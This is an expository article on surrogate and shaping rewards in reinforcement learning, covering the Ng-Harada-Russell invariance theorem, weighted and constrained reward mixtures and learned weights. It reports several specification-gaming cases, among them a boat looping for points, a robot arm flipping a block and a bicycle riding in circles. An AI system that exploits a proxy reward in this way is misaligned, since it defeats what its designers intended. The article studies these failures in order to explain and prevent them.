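# Surrogate rewards in reinforcement learning: combining a proxy with the task reward, how it goes wrong, and how to check it

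## The task reward, the surrogate and the designer's intention

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In many tasks, the reward that defines the goal is rare, delayed or hard to obtain. Designers then train the system on a signal that is easier to get, either alongside the task's own reward or in its place. This signal is called a surrogate, proxy or auxiliary reward. A system can become very good at collecting a surrogate reward without getting any better at what its designers wanted.

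OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark. The boat they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

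The CoastRunners score can reasonably be described in two ways. OpenAI treats it as the reward function itself, badly specified. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate progress that makes the real goal easier to learn. Which description fits better depends on whether "finish the race" counts as a stated task or only as something every player understands. Much of the confusion about surrogates comes from leaving such questions open.

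### States, actions and returns

At each step the learner is in some state (for the boat, its position, its speed and which targets are standing) and takes an action. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, and it assigns a probability to every action in every state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. Running it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions with a reward at each step, and the return is the sum of those rewards. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

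*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) gives an example with two steps. From the start the learner can go left, which pays 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next step, or right, which pays nothing now and 2 at the next step. Without discounting the returns are 1 and 2, so right is better. With discounting they are 0.5 + 0.5γ and 2γ, which are equal at γ = 1/3. At γ = 0.5 right is still better, by 1 to 0.75. At γ = 0.3 left is better, by 0.65 to 0.6, so the policy that maximises the discounted return collects half the total reward available, although the task hasn't changed. Engineers often keep γ well below 1 because deep reinforcement learning becomes unstable over long horizons, so what the learner maximises can differ from the task even before anyone adds a surrogate.

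### What the designer wants and what the designer writes down

The intended objective is what the designer wants. People can usually judge whether an outcome meets it, but they have no formula for it. The task reward is the reward that defines the task, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The surrogate reward is any other signal the designer uses alongside the task reward or in place of it.

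Many papers distinguish only two of these. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares the designer's preferences with a proxy reward that approximates them, because the preferences are too complex to specify exactly. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a suite of small test environments, each with a reward function that the learner observes and a performance function that it doesn't. Both papers compare an intention with a written reward, but neither separately represents a surrogate for the written reward, so their two-part comparison can mislead when such a surrogate is used.

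In a Lego-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues recount, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face. The task reward was therefore already a proxy for what the designers wanted. A fuller statement of the task would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

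Suppose a designer wants faster learning and adds a surrogate that gives reward for every millimetre the bottom face rises. The designer compares many policies and finds that the surrogate ranks them exactly as the task reward does. The surrogate is then faithful to the task reward, but the arm still flips the block. Comparing the two rewards can't reveal this fault, because both have it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a written reward is only an observation about what the designer wants, and should be interpreted in the context in which the designer wrote it. Designers have certain training situations in mind and pick a reward that leads to the right behaviour in those. The reward may therefore be a poor guide on a type of terrain that the designer never thought about.

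A surrogate can also come closer to the intention than the task reward does. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and added a requirement to land on the left. The true objective subtracted 80 points whenever the craft came to rest on the right without crashing. The standard hand-written reward ignores this requirement, and policies trained on it landed on the left 52% of the time. Policies trained on the verdicts of a language model that had read the requirement in plain words did so 97% to 100% of the time across all five runs. In an earlier attempt, the text descriptions given to the language model had left out velocities and leg contact, so it could not tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact, a flaw the task reward did not have.

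For some tasks, the task reward is hard to separate from the surrogate. There is no agreed formula for good driving, which involves progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, passenger comfort and the interests of people outside the car. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 included shaping in their reward functions, often without stating the true reward separately. One penalised changing lanes. Staying in lane is usually sensible, but the penalty also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues endorse the standard textbook advice to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. This also works fairly well as a rule for classifying rewards, with those for outcomes belonging in the task reward and those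 for particular ways of achieving them counting as surrogates.

### What surrogates are for

The most common surrogates are progress bonuses, which reward partial success on the way to a distant goal. The driving papers use many of them, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, and keeping a distance from other vehicles. Designers can build some progress bonuses with potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but most of the driving rewards have no such guarantee.

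Exploration bonuses reward the learner for trying things it has not tried lately, whether or not doing so earns any task reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors and sees a worm only when standing on it. The task reward was 1 for each worm eaten. A bird trained on that reward alone ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, while a bird moving at random ate 0.006. The researchers then searched for the best mixture of the task reward and a recency bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The best mixture weighted eating by 0.147 and recency by 0.989, and a bird trained on it ate 0.0745 worms per step. A learner that could keep track of which corridors it had already searched ate 0.1153 worms per step.

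The recency bonus, which corresponds to nothing the designer wants, helps because it makes up for something the bird lacks, in this case memory. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The benefit disappeared once it could plan eight steps, as far as it ever needed to look.

A step score, or process reward, grades each step of a solution separately. The learner can use these grades to find which line of a long mathematical argument went wrong, whereas a score for the final answer shows only that there is an error somewhere.

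Designers of language models also reward qualities of the text itself. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, lists rewards for "understandability" (precision, clarity and grammar) and for the relevance of each sentence, alongside rewards for sound reasoning and for following instructions. Designers can also penalize length. This can offset a preference for verbose answers, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of language models used as graders.

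The last purpose is to save money and time. A physician can review a drafted clinical note and a lawyer can check a legal brief, but neither can do it for the many thousands of outputs that training needs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies the common remedy of using a cheap automatic judge in the expert's place. In *Thomson*, the experts' calibration is still the basis for trusting a reward at all. Repeating the expert review after every change to a judge's prompt, scoring criteria or underlying model is impractical, so the developers first screen candidate judges with a cheaper reliability test.

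The automatic scores used on language models come from reward models, judges or verifiers. A reward model is a neural network trained on pairs of answers to give the higher score to the answer people preferred. A judge is a language model that reads an output and grading instructions, then returns a verdict. A verifier is a fixed procedure that checks an output against something definite, such as a known answer or the result of running a program.

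Judges and verifiers are easy to confuse when the output is code. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge reads a Python solution to a school mathematics problem and answers Yes or No, without anyone running the program. A verifier would run it and compare the result with the correct answer. Judges can also work through a list of criteria. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the reward for a criterion with weight w is w if the judge outputs "True" and 0 otherwise.

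### The objective in language-model training

A language model is a policy: given a prompt x, it produces a response y with some probability π(y|x). Training starts from a reference policy π₀, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Maximising the reward alone would be risky, since, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the start:

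E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from the trained policy π. It is zero when π matches the reference policy π₀ and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π₀. The mathematics is the same whether r is a task reward, a surrogate or a combination.

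This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove the result, let q be the distribution on the right-hand side. Rearranging the objective gives (1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = q, so the objective has its unique maximum there. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and earlier reinforcement learning, and remarks that work on language models largely rediscovered it.

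Training multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(β times the response's reward). Dandapanthula and colleagues call β the optimisation pressure. Suppose the reference policy gives one kind of response 2 percent of the time, and that kind scores one point higher than everything else. Its share rises to about 5 percent at β = 1, 53 percent at β = 4 and 98 percent at β = 8. A response that starts with probability zero stays at zero for any β, so as β grows without limit, only the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy could produce remain.

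Many papers, including *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), multiply the KL term by β where the formula above uses 1/β, so a large β in those papers means weak optimisation. The exact solution is an idealisation, because nobody can enumerate all possible responses. Instead, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, the model samples responses, receives the score together with the KL penalty, and updates step by step. The standard algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), only approximates the exact maximum.

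### Other things called surrogates

The function that PPO maximises at each update is also called a "surrogate objective", which can cause confusion. It is a surrogate in the sense of a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces one that is awkward to optimise. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026) uses "surrogate" in this sense to describe a differentiable replacement for a cost. A surrogate loss changes how the optimiser computes its steps towards a given goal, whereas a surrogate reward changes which behaviour is rewarded. The distinction can blur when the replacement function has a different optimum from the original.

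In an auxiliary prediction task, the designer trains the network to predict something, such as the next image from the boat's camera, in the hope of giving it a more useful internal representation of the game. This differs from a surrogate reward because good predictions earn no reward, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Surrogate models, as in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (2026), are fast approximations of a slow simulator. They replace the environment and leave the reward unchanged.

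Even when "surrogate" does mean a reward, it covers quite different situations. Tessler and Mannor have full access to the task reward but lack an algorithm that can plan far enough ahead to maximise it. They therefore look for a surrogate whose discounted return ranks trajectories in the same order as the undiscounted task reward. In their left-or-right example, one solution is to divide the reward at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.3, the second-step rewards become about 1.67 on the left and 6.67 on the right. Discounting shrinks them back to 0.5 and 2, so the learner goes right. For larger problems, they train a network on pairs of past trajectories to produce such a surrogate, and the learner receives only that network's output as its reward. On Hopper, a simulated robot-control task, this raised the average return from about 3,200 to about 3,400 at γ = 0.99, the discount factor at which the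 ordinary method did best.

Dandapanthula and colleagues use a language-model judge as a surrogate to score clinical notes for completeness. The true reward is expert review, which they can get for only a few notes, so they propose correcting the judge with those few labels before training begins. Tessler and Mannor, by contrast, can check their surrogate against the task reward on every trajectory they record. With so few expert reviews, an error in the clinical judge can go unnoticed. One such error is that the judge gives credit for documented vital signs even when they are invented, so it overrates those notes. Physician review was not feasible even for the experiment, so a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the "true" ratings. The intended objective is what a physician would want from the note, GPT-5.6 Terra's rating is a written-down approximation to it, and the completeness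 judge is a surrogate for that approximation.

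## Surrogates that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus for progress can stop a learner from finishing its task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected the bonus on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

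Klassen's (2016) course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to four positions in a line, with a goal beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, the move into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. The best route from the first position takes three moves and then enters the goal, for a return of 97.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each forward move between positions. A forward move now has a reward of 2 and a backward move still has a reward of −1, so a trip one step forward and back totals 1 instead of −2. Riding straight to the goal returns 106, riding there after one such detour returns 107, and riding there after ten returns 116. With no time limit, the learner can always increase its return by making one more detour before reaching the goal.

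The remedy is to take the bonus back whenever the learner moves backward. The four positions get scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, called potentials, and the goal also gets 9. The shaped reward for each move is the original reward plus the potential of the position where the move ends, minus the potential of the position where it began. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now earns −4, so a round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping. Shaping raises the return of the direct ride from 97 to 106. Every other ride from the first position to the goal also gains 9, however many backward moves it includes, so the ranking of rides doesn't change.

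### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Their setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states and actions, a probability for each next state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. A shaping reward F is potential-based if there is a function Φ, giving one number to each state, such that

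F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner trains on R + F. A policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. The theorem holds for any Φ, including one that ranks the states backwards.

The proof starts from Q(s, a), the highest expected return the learner can get after taking action a in state s. This satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

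Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)] − Φ(s)

Now add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

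Write Q̂(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The two potential terms after R are exactly F, so

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards and potentials, it has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal action values under shaping. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change which action is best.

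The same steps work for any fixed policy if the policy's own choice of action replaces the maximum. A policy that falls 5 points short of the optimum under the shaped reward therefore also falls 5 points short under the task reward. For this reason, some measures of distance between rewards ignore differences due to potential-based shaping.

Adding up the shaping rewards along a trajectory gives the same result. The potential of each state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps the discounted total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀) under every policy. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to conservative vector fields in physics, where the work done between two points doesn't depend on the path.

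Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a loop can still earn shaping reward. With γ = 0.9 and two neighbouring states with potentials −10 and −7, moving from the first to the second earns 3.7 and returning earns −2, so a round trip earns 1.9 after discounting. Repeating it forever earns 10. But every other policy that starts in the first state also earns 10 in total from shaping, so shaping gives looping no advantage.

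### When only potentials are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the task reward by a positive constant, any change that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* add that the proof assumes "complete" transition dynamics, which another set of notes, *Inverse RL*, describes as freedom to pick the transitions arbitrarily. So each of these unsafe changes makes a worse policy optimal in some environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand.

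In the line of four positions, a bonus of 1 for each forward move, with nothing deducted on retreat, is not potential-based. Riding straight to the goal is still best, because a round trip earns −1 in total. If the penalty per move were only 0.4, a round trip would earn +0.2 and the learner would loop. A designer who knows the environment well can therefore use a wider range of bonuses than the theorem covers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies in a given task.

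### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, but the ideal one is the optimal value of each state, meaning the highest expected return from that state on. With that potential, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. The learner can then pick the best action by looking one step ahead. Designers don't know these values before training, so they use estimates.

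In their first experiment, Ng and colleagues used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that a step aimed at the goal makes about 0.8 units of progress, so they set the potential to minus the number of grid moves to the goal, divided by 0.8. On a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the potential at the start is −22.5. They compared this potential with a potential half as large and with no shaping.

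In the second experiment, the learner had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included n, the number of flags collected so far. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is an estimate of the steps needed to go directly to the goal, so each flag raised the potential by a fifth of t. The researchers also tried a more finely tuned estimate. Klassen concludes that potential functions can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

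### Shaping as a starting guess

For a learner that keeps its action values in a table, potential-based shaping does the same job as a choice of starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, an algorithm that repeatedly corrects its estimate of Q(s, a). After each move it computes an error,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

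where r is the reward just received, and shifts the estimate by a fraction of that error.

Wiewiora compares a learner that starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards with one that starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives none. Suppose both go through the same moves, and up to some point their tables have changed by the same amounts. On the next move, the first learner's error contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because the shaping reward is part of r. The second learner's error contains the same quantity because its estimates for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). The errors are therefore equal, so both tables change by the same amount again, and by induction this holds throughout training.

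The tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action within a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values behaves identically for both learners. These rules include the greedy rule and the common exploration rules, such as taking a random action a small fraction of the time. In the four-position line, the potentials act as an initial guess that each position is worth 3 more than the one before. The true optimal values are 97, 98, 99 and 100, so the guess has the right order but the wrong spacing, which learning corrects.

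Wiewiora concludes that a designer working with a table should set the starting values and leave the reward alone. He expects shaping to be more useful where states are continuous and no table exists. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks without qualification, because correcting one estimate in a network also changes others.

### What happens when an episode ends

Many tasks end after a finite number of steps, and then the term γ^T Φ(s_T) doesn't vanish. It depends on where and when the episode ends, and the learner can influence both. The standard remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Bahrpeyma notes that this condition came after the 1999 theorem, and that designers must impose it explicitly when a network learns the potential. In Klassen's line the goal has a potential of 9, which is harmless because there is only one goal and no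 discounting. Subtracting 9 from every potential would make the goal's potential zero without changing the shaping rewards.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, checked the theorem on a small problem where this matters more. Moving forward from the first of three states leads to the second, and moving forward again ends the episode with a reward of 1. The only other action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the learner to the first state. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is to move forward twice, which has a value of 0.9. With a potential of 1 in every state, they report a shaped value of 0.71. The correct shaped value is 0.9 minus the starting potential, or −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is the terminal state's potential discounted over two steps, so they had not set that potential to zero.

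The best policy was the same under all four potentials tried, but others can change it. With a potential of −3 in every state, including the terminal one, finishing is worth 1.47. Moving between the first two states forever is worth about 2.53, so the learner does better by never finishing. If only the terminal potential is changed to zero, finishing is worth 3.9 and is best again.

### Potentials that change during training

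Designers often want to improve a potential as the learner gathers experience. Bahrpeyma credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with the theorem for this case. If Φ_k is the potential in use at step k, the shaping reward must be

γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The learner gains a state's current potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves, so everything between the first and last steps still cancels. The total is again −Φ₀(s₀) plus a final term. The potentials must be bounded and known when the learner uses them, and any terminal potential must not depend on the learner's actions.

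Recent papers disagree about how widely this result applies. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on it to keep improving a potential throughout training and state that policy invariance still holds. Bahrpeyma argues that the guarantee applies to the original states only in limited cases. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, state the classical result only for fixed potentials and do not claim invariance for their own method.

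Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a state. When potentials change, the reward for the same move depends on when the learner makes it. If the potentials follow a schedule fixed in advance, adding the time to the state makes the shaped problem an ordinary decision process again. If they come from the learner's own value estimates or its store of past experience, the state must include those as well. Bahrpeyma accepts that invariance may hold for this enlarged process, but says this doesn't imply invariance for the original task.

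The other difficulty arises because many algorithms keep past moves in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Suppose the buffer holds a round trip between the first two positions of the line, recorded when their potentials were 0 and 3, and the potentials are now 2 and 5. If the designer updates only the arrival potentials, the shaping rewards are 5 − 0 and 2 − 3, a total of 4. The round trip's total reward then appears to be 2 when it should be −2. If the designer updates both potentials for each move, the shaping rewards are 3 and −3, which cancel.

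Müller and Kudenko recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer after every update to the potential. Provided they recompute the potential at the states before and after each move, the learner faces a series of problems, each with a fixed potential and the same optimal policies as the original task. This follows from the 1999 theorem without the 2012 one. Neither theorem establishes that a neural network will converge while its reward keeps changing. Bahrpeyma treats that as a separate, open question.

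Zheng and colleagues have further reasons for not claiming invariance. They train language-model agents on multi-step tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, where the only reward comes at the end. An agent might open the cabinet but then wander off and fail, and it would get no credit for the useful step. They estimate each state's potential as the average return of all the attempts that passed through it, and credit an action for leading to a state with a higher potential. They then rescale these differences among actions taken from the same state and weight them more heavily on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds. After rescaling, the terms no longer cancel along a trajectory, so the method would lack the guarantee even with fixed potentials.

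### Potentials from vision-language and language models

A potential assigns a score to every state, and designers have usually had to write it by hand. Müller and Kudenko obtain theirs from a vision-language model. They show the model two images from a robot simulation and a short description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to the goal. They then train a network on the answers and rescale its output to between 0 and 0.9. Terminal states get a potential of zero, so when the agent reaches the goal, shaping only subtracts the potential of the previous state. The task reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the total reward for that step is still positive.

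The vision-language models were often wrong. The researchers tested them on 10,000 image comparisons for each of seven tasks. Accuracy ranged from 47.7 percent for opening a drawer to 75.3 percent for a task with a microwave, while always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5 percent of the time. On the four tasks that used the model Ovis2, it chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time.

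Müller and Kudenko compared two ways of using such answers. Their own method used the network's score as a potential. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used the score directly as a reward, and they added the task reward to it. Both methods helped on the window and microwave tasks. On the button, burner and light-switch tasks, the direct reward interfered with learning a good policy, but the potential still sped up learning compared with the task reward alone. On the drawer and door tasks, where the model did no better than chance, the potential helped only slightly but did no worse than the task reward alone. Each result is an average over five training runs.

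They also replaced the model with an artificial labeller whose accuracy they could set, and ran the door task 20 times at each setting. Learning was clearly faster once accuracy reached 60 percent. Below 50 percent, the learner tended to do worse at first than without shaping. It still learned the task when every label was wrong, as expected from the theorem. All the shaped versions eventually did better than the unshaped one, and the researchers suggest that shaping may have made exploration more efficient even when it was misleading. If so, some of the benefit in their main results may not come from the accuracy of the vision-language model's labels.

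Hounwanou and colleagues propose using a language model in a similar way. The model divides a task into subgoals and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one, and this rating becomes the potential. They claim that the ratings can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies. But when the subgoal changes, their formula scores the agent's arrival in a state against the old subgoal and its next departure against the new one, so the two scores may not cancel. If the agent finishes a subgoal with a rating of 1 and its rating on the next one starts at 0, it gains 1 on arrival and loses nothing on departure, so it keeps a bonus for completing the subgoal. Scoring the arrival against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation. Their three-state check could not reveal this problem because it had no subgoals.

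Their pilot experiment does not test the shaping either. They turned it off because running the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent using the language model's subgoals succeeded 9.3 percent of the time, against 28.1 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Each method was run three times, and the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped. The subgoals' wording never matched the phrases the program used to detect completion, so the agent never moved past its first subgoal.

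Potentials can also come from predictions about a language model's own output. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) trains a network to predict, at each token, how much of the response remains. It lists policy-invariant shaping as a possible use but leaves reinforcement learning experiments to future work. If training doesn't discount and the potential is zero at the end of a response, shaping subtracts the same constant from the reward of every response to a given prompt. In the exact solution for language-model training, the normaliser Z(x) cancels this constant, so the ideal policy stays the same at any optimisation pressure. Such shaping therefore cannot shorten the ideal policy's answers; doing so would require an actual length penalty.

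### Slow learning and wrong tasks

The theorem is about which policies are best, not how quickly a learner will find one. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration. Wiewiora's equivalence helps explain why. In tasks where the learner must first stumble on a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high keep the search time polynomial, because an action's estimated value falls after the learner tries it, which leads the learner to try others. A potential that makes the starting values too low can therefore make a feasible task impractical.

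The theorem also does not guarantee good behaviour from a learner that stops early. Every policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount with or without shaping, but shaping changes which policies the learner passes through, and so which one it has when training ends. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning with neural networks, even though in the idealised setting this changes the return only by a constant and should make no difference.

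Finally, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even when the task reward is flawed. It would not have stopped the robot arm from flipping the Lego block, because flipping it was already the best way to earn the task reward. A good potential might only have helped the arm learn to flip the block sooner.

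## Rules for adding a surrogate to the task reward

Most surrogates are not potentials. A bonus for short answers or a score for each step of a solution can change which policy is best, so the designer has to decide how much influence it gets. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

combined reward = task reward + w × surrogate reward

Suppose policy A has a task return of 10 and a surrogate return of 2, while policy B has returns of 9 and 7. If the surrogate is added with weight w, their combined returns are 10 + 2w and 9 + 7w, which are equal at w = 0.2. Training favours A below that weight and B above it. The threshold is B's shortfall in task return, 1, divided by its advantage in surrogate return, 5.

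A designer can't work out this threshold for every policy the learner might find, but can limit the loss. If B has the highest combined return, its task return is below A's by at most w times its lead over A on the surrogate. For example, if no two policies differ by more than 5 on the surrogate, a weight of 0.3 lowers the task return by at most 1.5. There is no such guarantee when the surrogate return has no upper limit. The bicycle's progress bonus had none, so with unlimited time no positive weight would have been safe.

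Some compromises between task and surrogate reward can't be reached with any fixed weight w. Suppose a designer thinks the best compromise is policy C, which earns 9.5 on the task and 4 on the surrogate. At w = 0.2, A and B both total 10.4 and C totals 10.3. A beats C at lower weights and B beats C at higher ones, so no choice of w makes C the highest-scoring policy.

### Constraints, fading weights and exploration bonuses

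The designer can instead choose the policy with the highest surrogate return among those that earn at least 9.5 on the task. This rules out B, however well it does on the surrogate, and selects C over A. The designer only has to decide how much task performance can be lost, not how many surrogate points equal one task point. The designer can also swap the roles and have the learner maximise the task reward subject to a limit on, for example, the length of its answers.

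The usual way to train under a constraint goes back to a weighted sum but adjusts the weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. The algorithm raises the weight on the task reward when the task return is below 9.5 and lowers it when the return is above 9.5. This doesn't necessarily lead to C. A learner that follows A in half its episodes and B in the other half averages 9.5 on the task and 4.5 on the surrogate, which satisfies the constraint with a higher surrogate return than C. A constraint on the average therefore allows many individual episodes to fall below 9.5.

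Another option is to anneal the weight, or gradually reduce it to zero. If w starts at 0.5, B is the best policy until w falls below 0.2, and then A is. By the end, the learner trains on the task reward alone, so the surrogate no longer affects which policy is best. The surrogate can still affect which policy the learner ends up with, because a learner that has followed B for most of its training may have almost stopped trying the actions that A needs, and so fail to learn A even after the surrogate is removed.

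Many exploration bonuses fade without a schedule. A common form is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has taken an action in a given state. The bonus is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth time, so it is low in familiar states and high in new ones. In large problems, where the learner almost never sees the same state twice, designers often train a network to predict what comes next and use its error as a measure of novelty. This can go wrong near anything random, such as a screen showing static, because the prediction error there never goes away. The recency bonus that Sorg and colleagues gave their worm-hunting bird also doesn't fade, and shouldn't, because it makes up for a memory the bird never acquires.

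### Learning the weights

Designers can also leave the choice of weights to an algorithm. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, propose a method called BARFI, which trains the learner on

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · task reward + φ₃(s) · surrogate reward

The weights φ₂ and φ₃ can differ between states, and φ₁ is an extra, learned reward. An inner loop trains a policy on this mixture. An outer loop measures the policy's return on the task reward alone and adjusts all three functions to raise that return. If the surrogate leads to policies that do badly on the task, the outer loop reduces the surrogate's weight.

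Retraining the policy for every possible adjustment to the weights would take too long. Instead, Gupta and colleagues calculate how the converged policy would shift if the weights changed slightly, using the fact that the inner loop's average update is zero once it has converged. The outer loop also learns the discount factor, with a penalty for large values. Ignoring the surrogate everywhere could be as good a solution as any other without this penalty, which favors mixtures that let the learner find out quickly whether an action was good.

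One test of BARFI used CartPole, a task in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. When the surrogate rewarded the actions of a policy known to be bad, adding it directly to the task reward gave an average score of 9, while BARFI scored 476. When the surrogate rewarded the actions of a good policy, the plain sum scored 499 and BARFI 487. Another test used MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a bonus for high speed is only partly helpful. The plain sum scored 0.63 and BARFI 0.90, and the best score in the comparison was 0.99. Learning the weights therefore lowered the score only slightly when the surrogate was good and prevented most of the loss when it was bad.

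In a small grid world with 100 points for reaching the goal and 50 for entering the centre square, a learner can score more by entering the centre repeatedly than by going to the goal. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre. The paper also reports that potential-based shaping failed on several of these tasks, but the surrogates there depended on the action as well as the state, and the invariance theorem for state potentials doesn't cover that case.

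BARFI needs a task reward that it can measure often enough to compare policies. If no mixture ever leads the learner to the goal, the outer loop has no signal for adjusting the mixture. Like potential-based shaping, BARFI can't correct a flawed task reward.

### Paying a bonus only for correct answers

Suppose a language model's long answers are right 80 percent of the time and its short ones 70 percent. The task reward is 1 for a right answer, and the designer wants to add a bonus of 0.12 for a short one. If every short answer gets the bonus, short answers average 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82, which is more than the 0.80 that long answers average. If only correct short answers get the bonus, short answers average 0.70 × 1.12 = 0.784, which is less than long answers average. Making one reward conditional on another is called gating.

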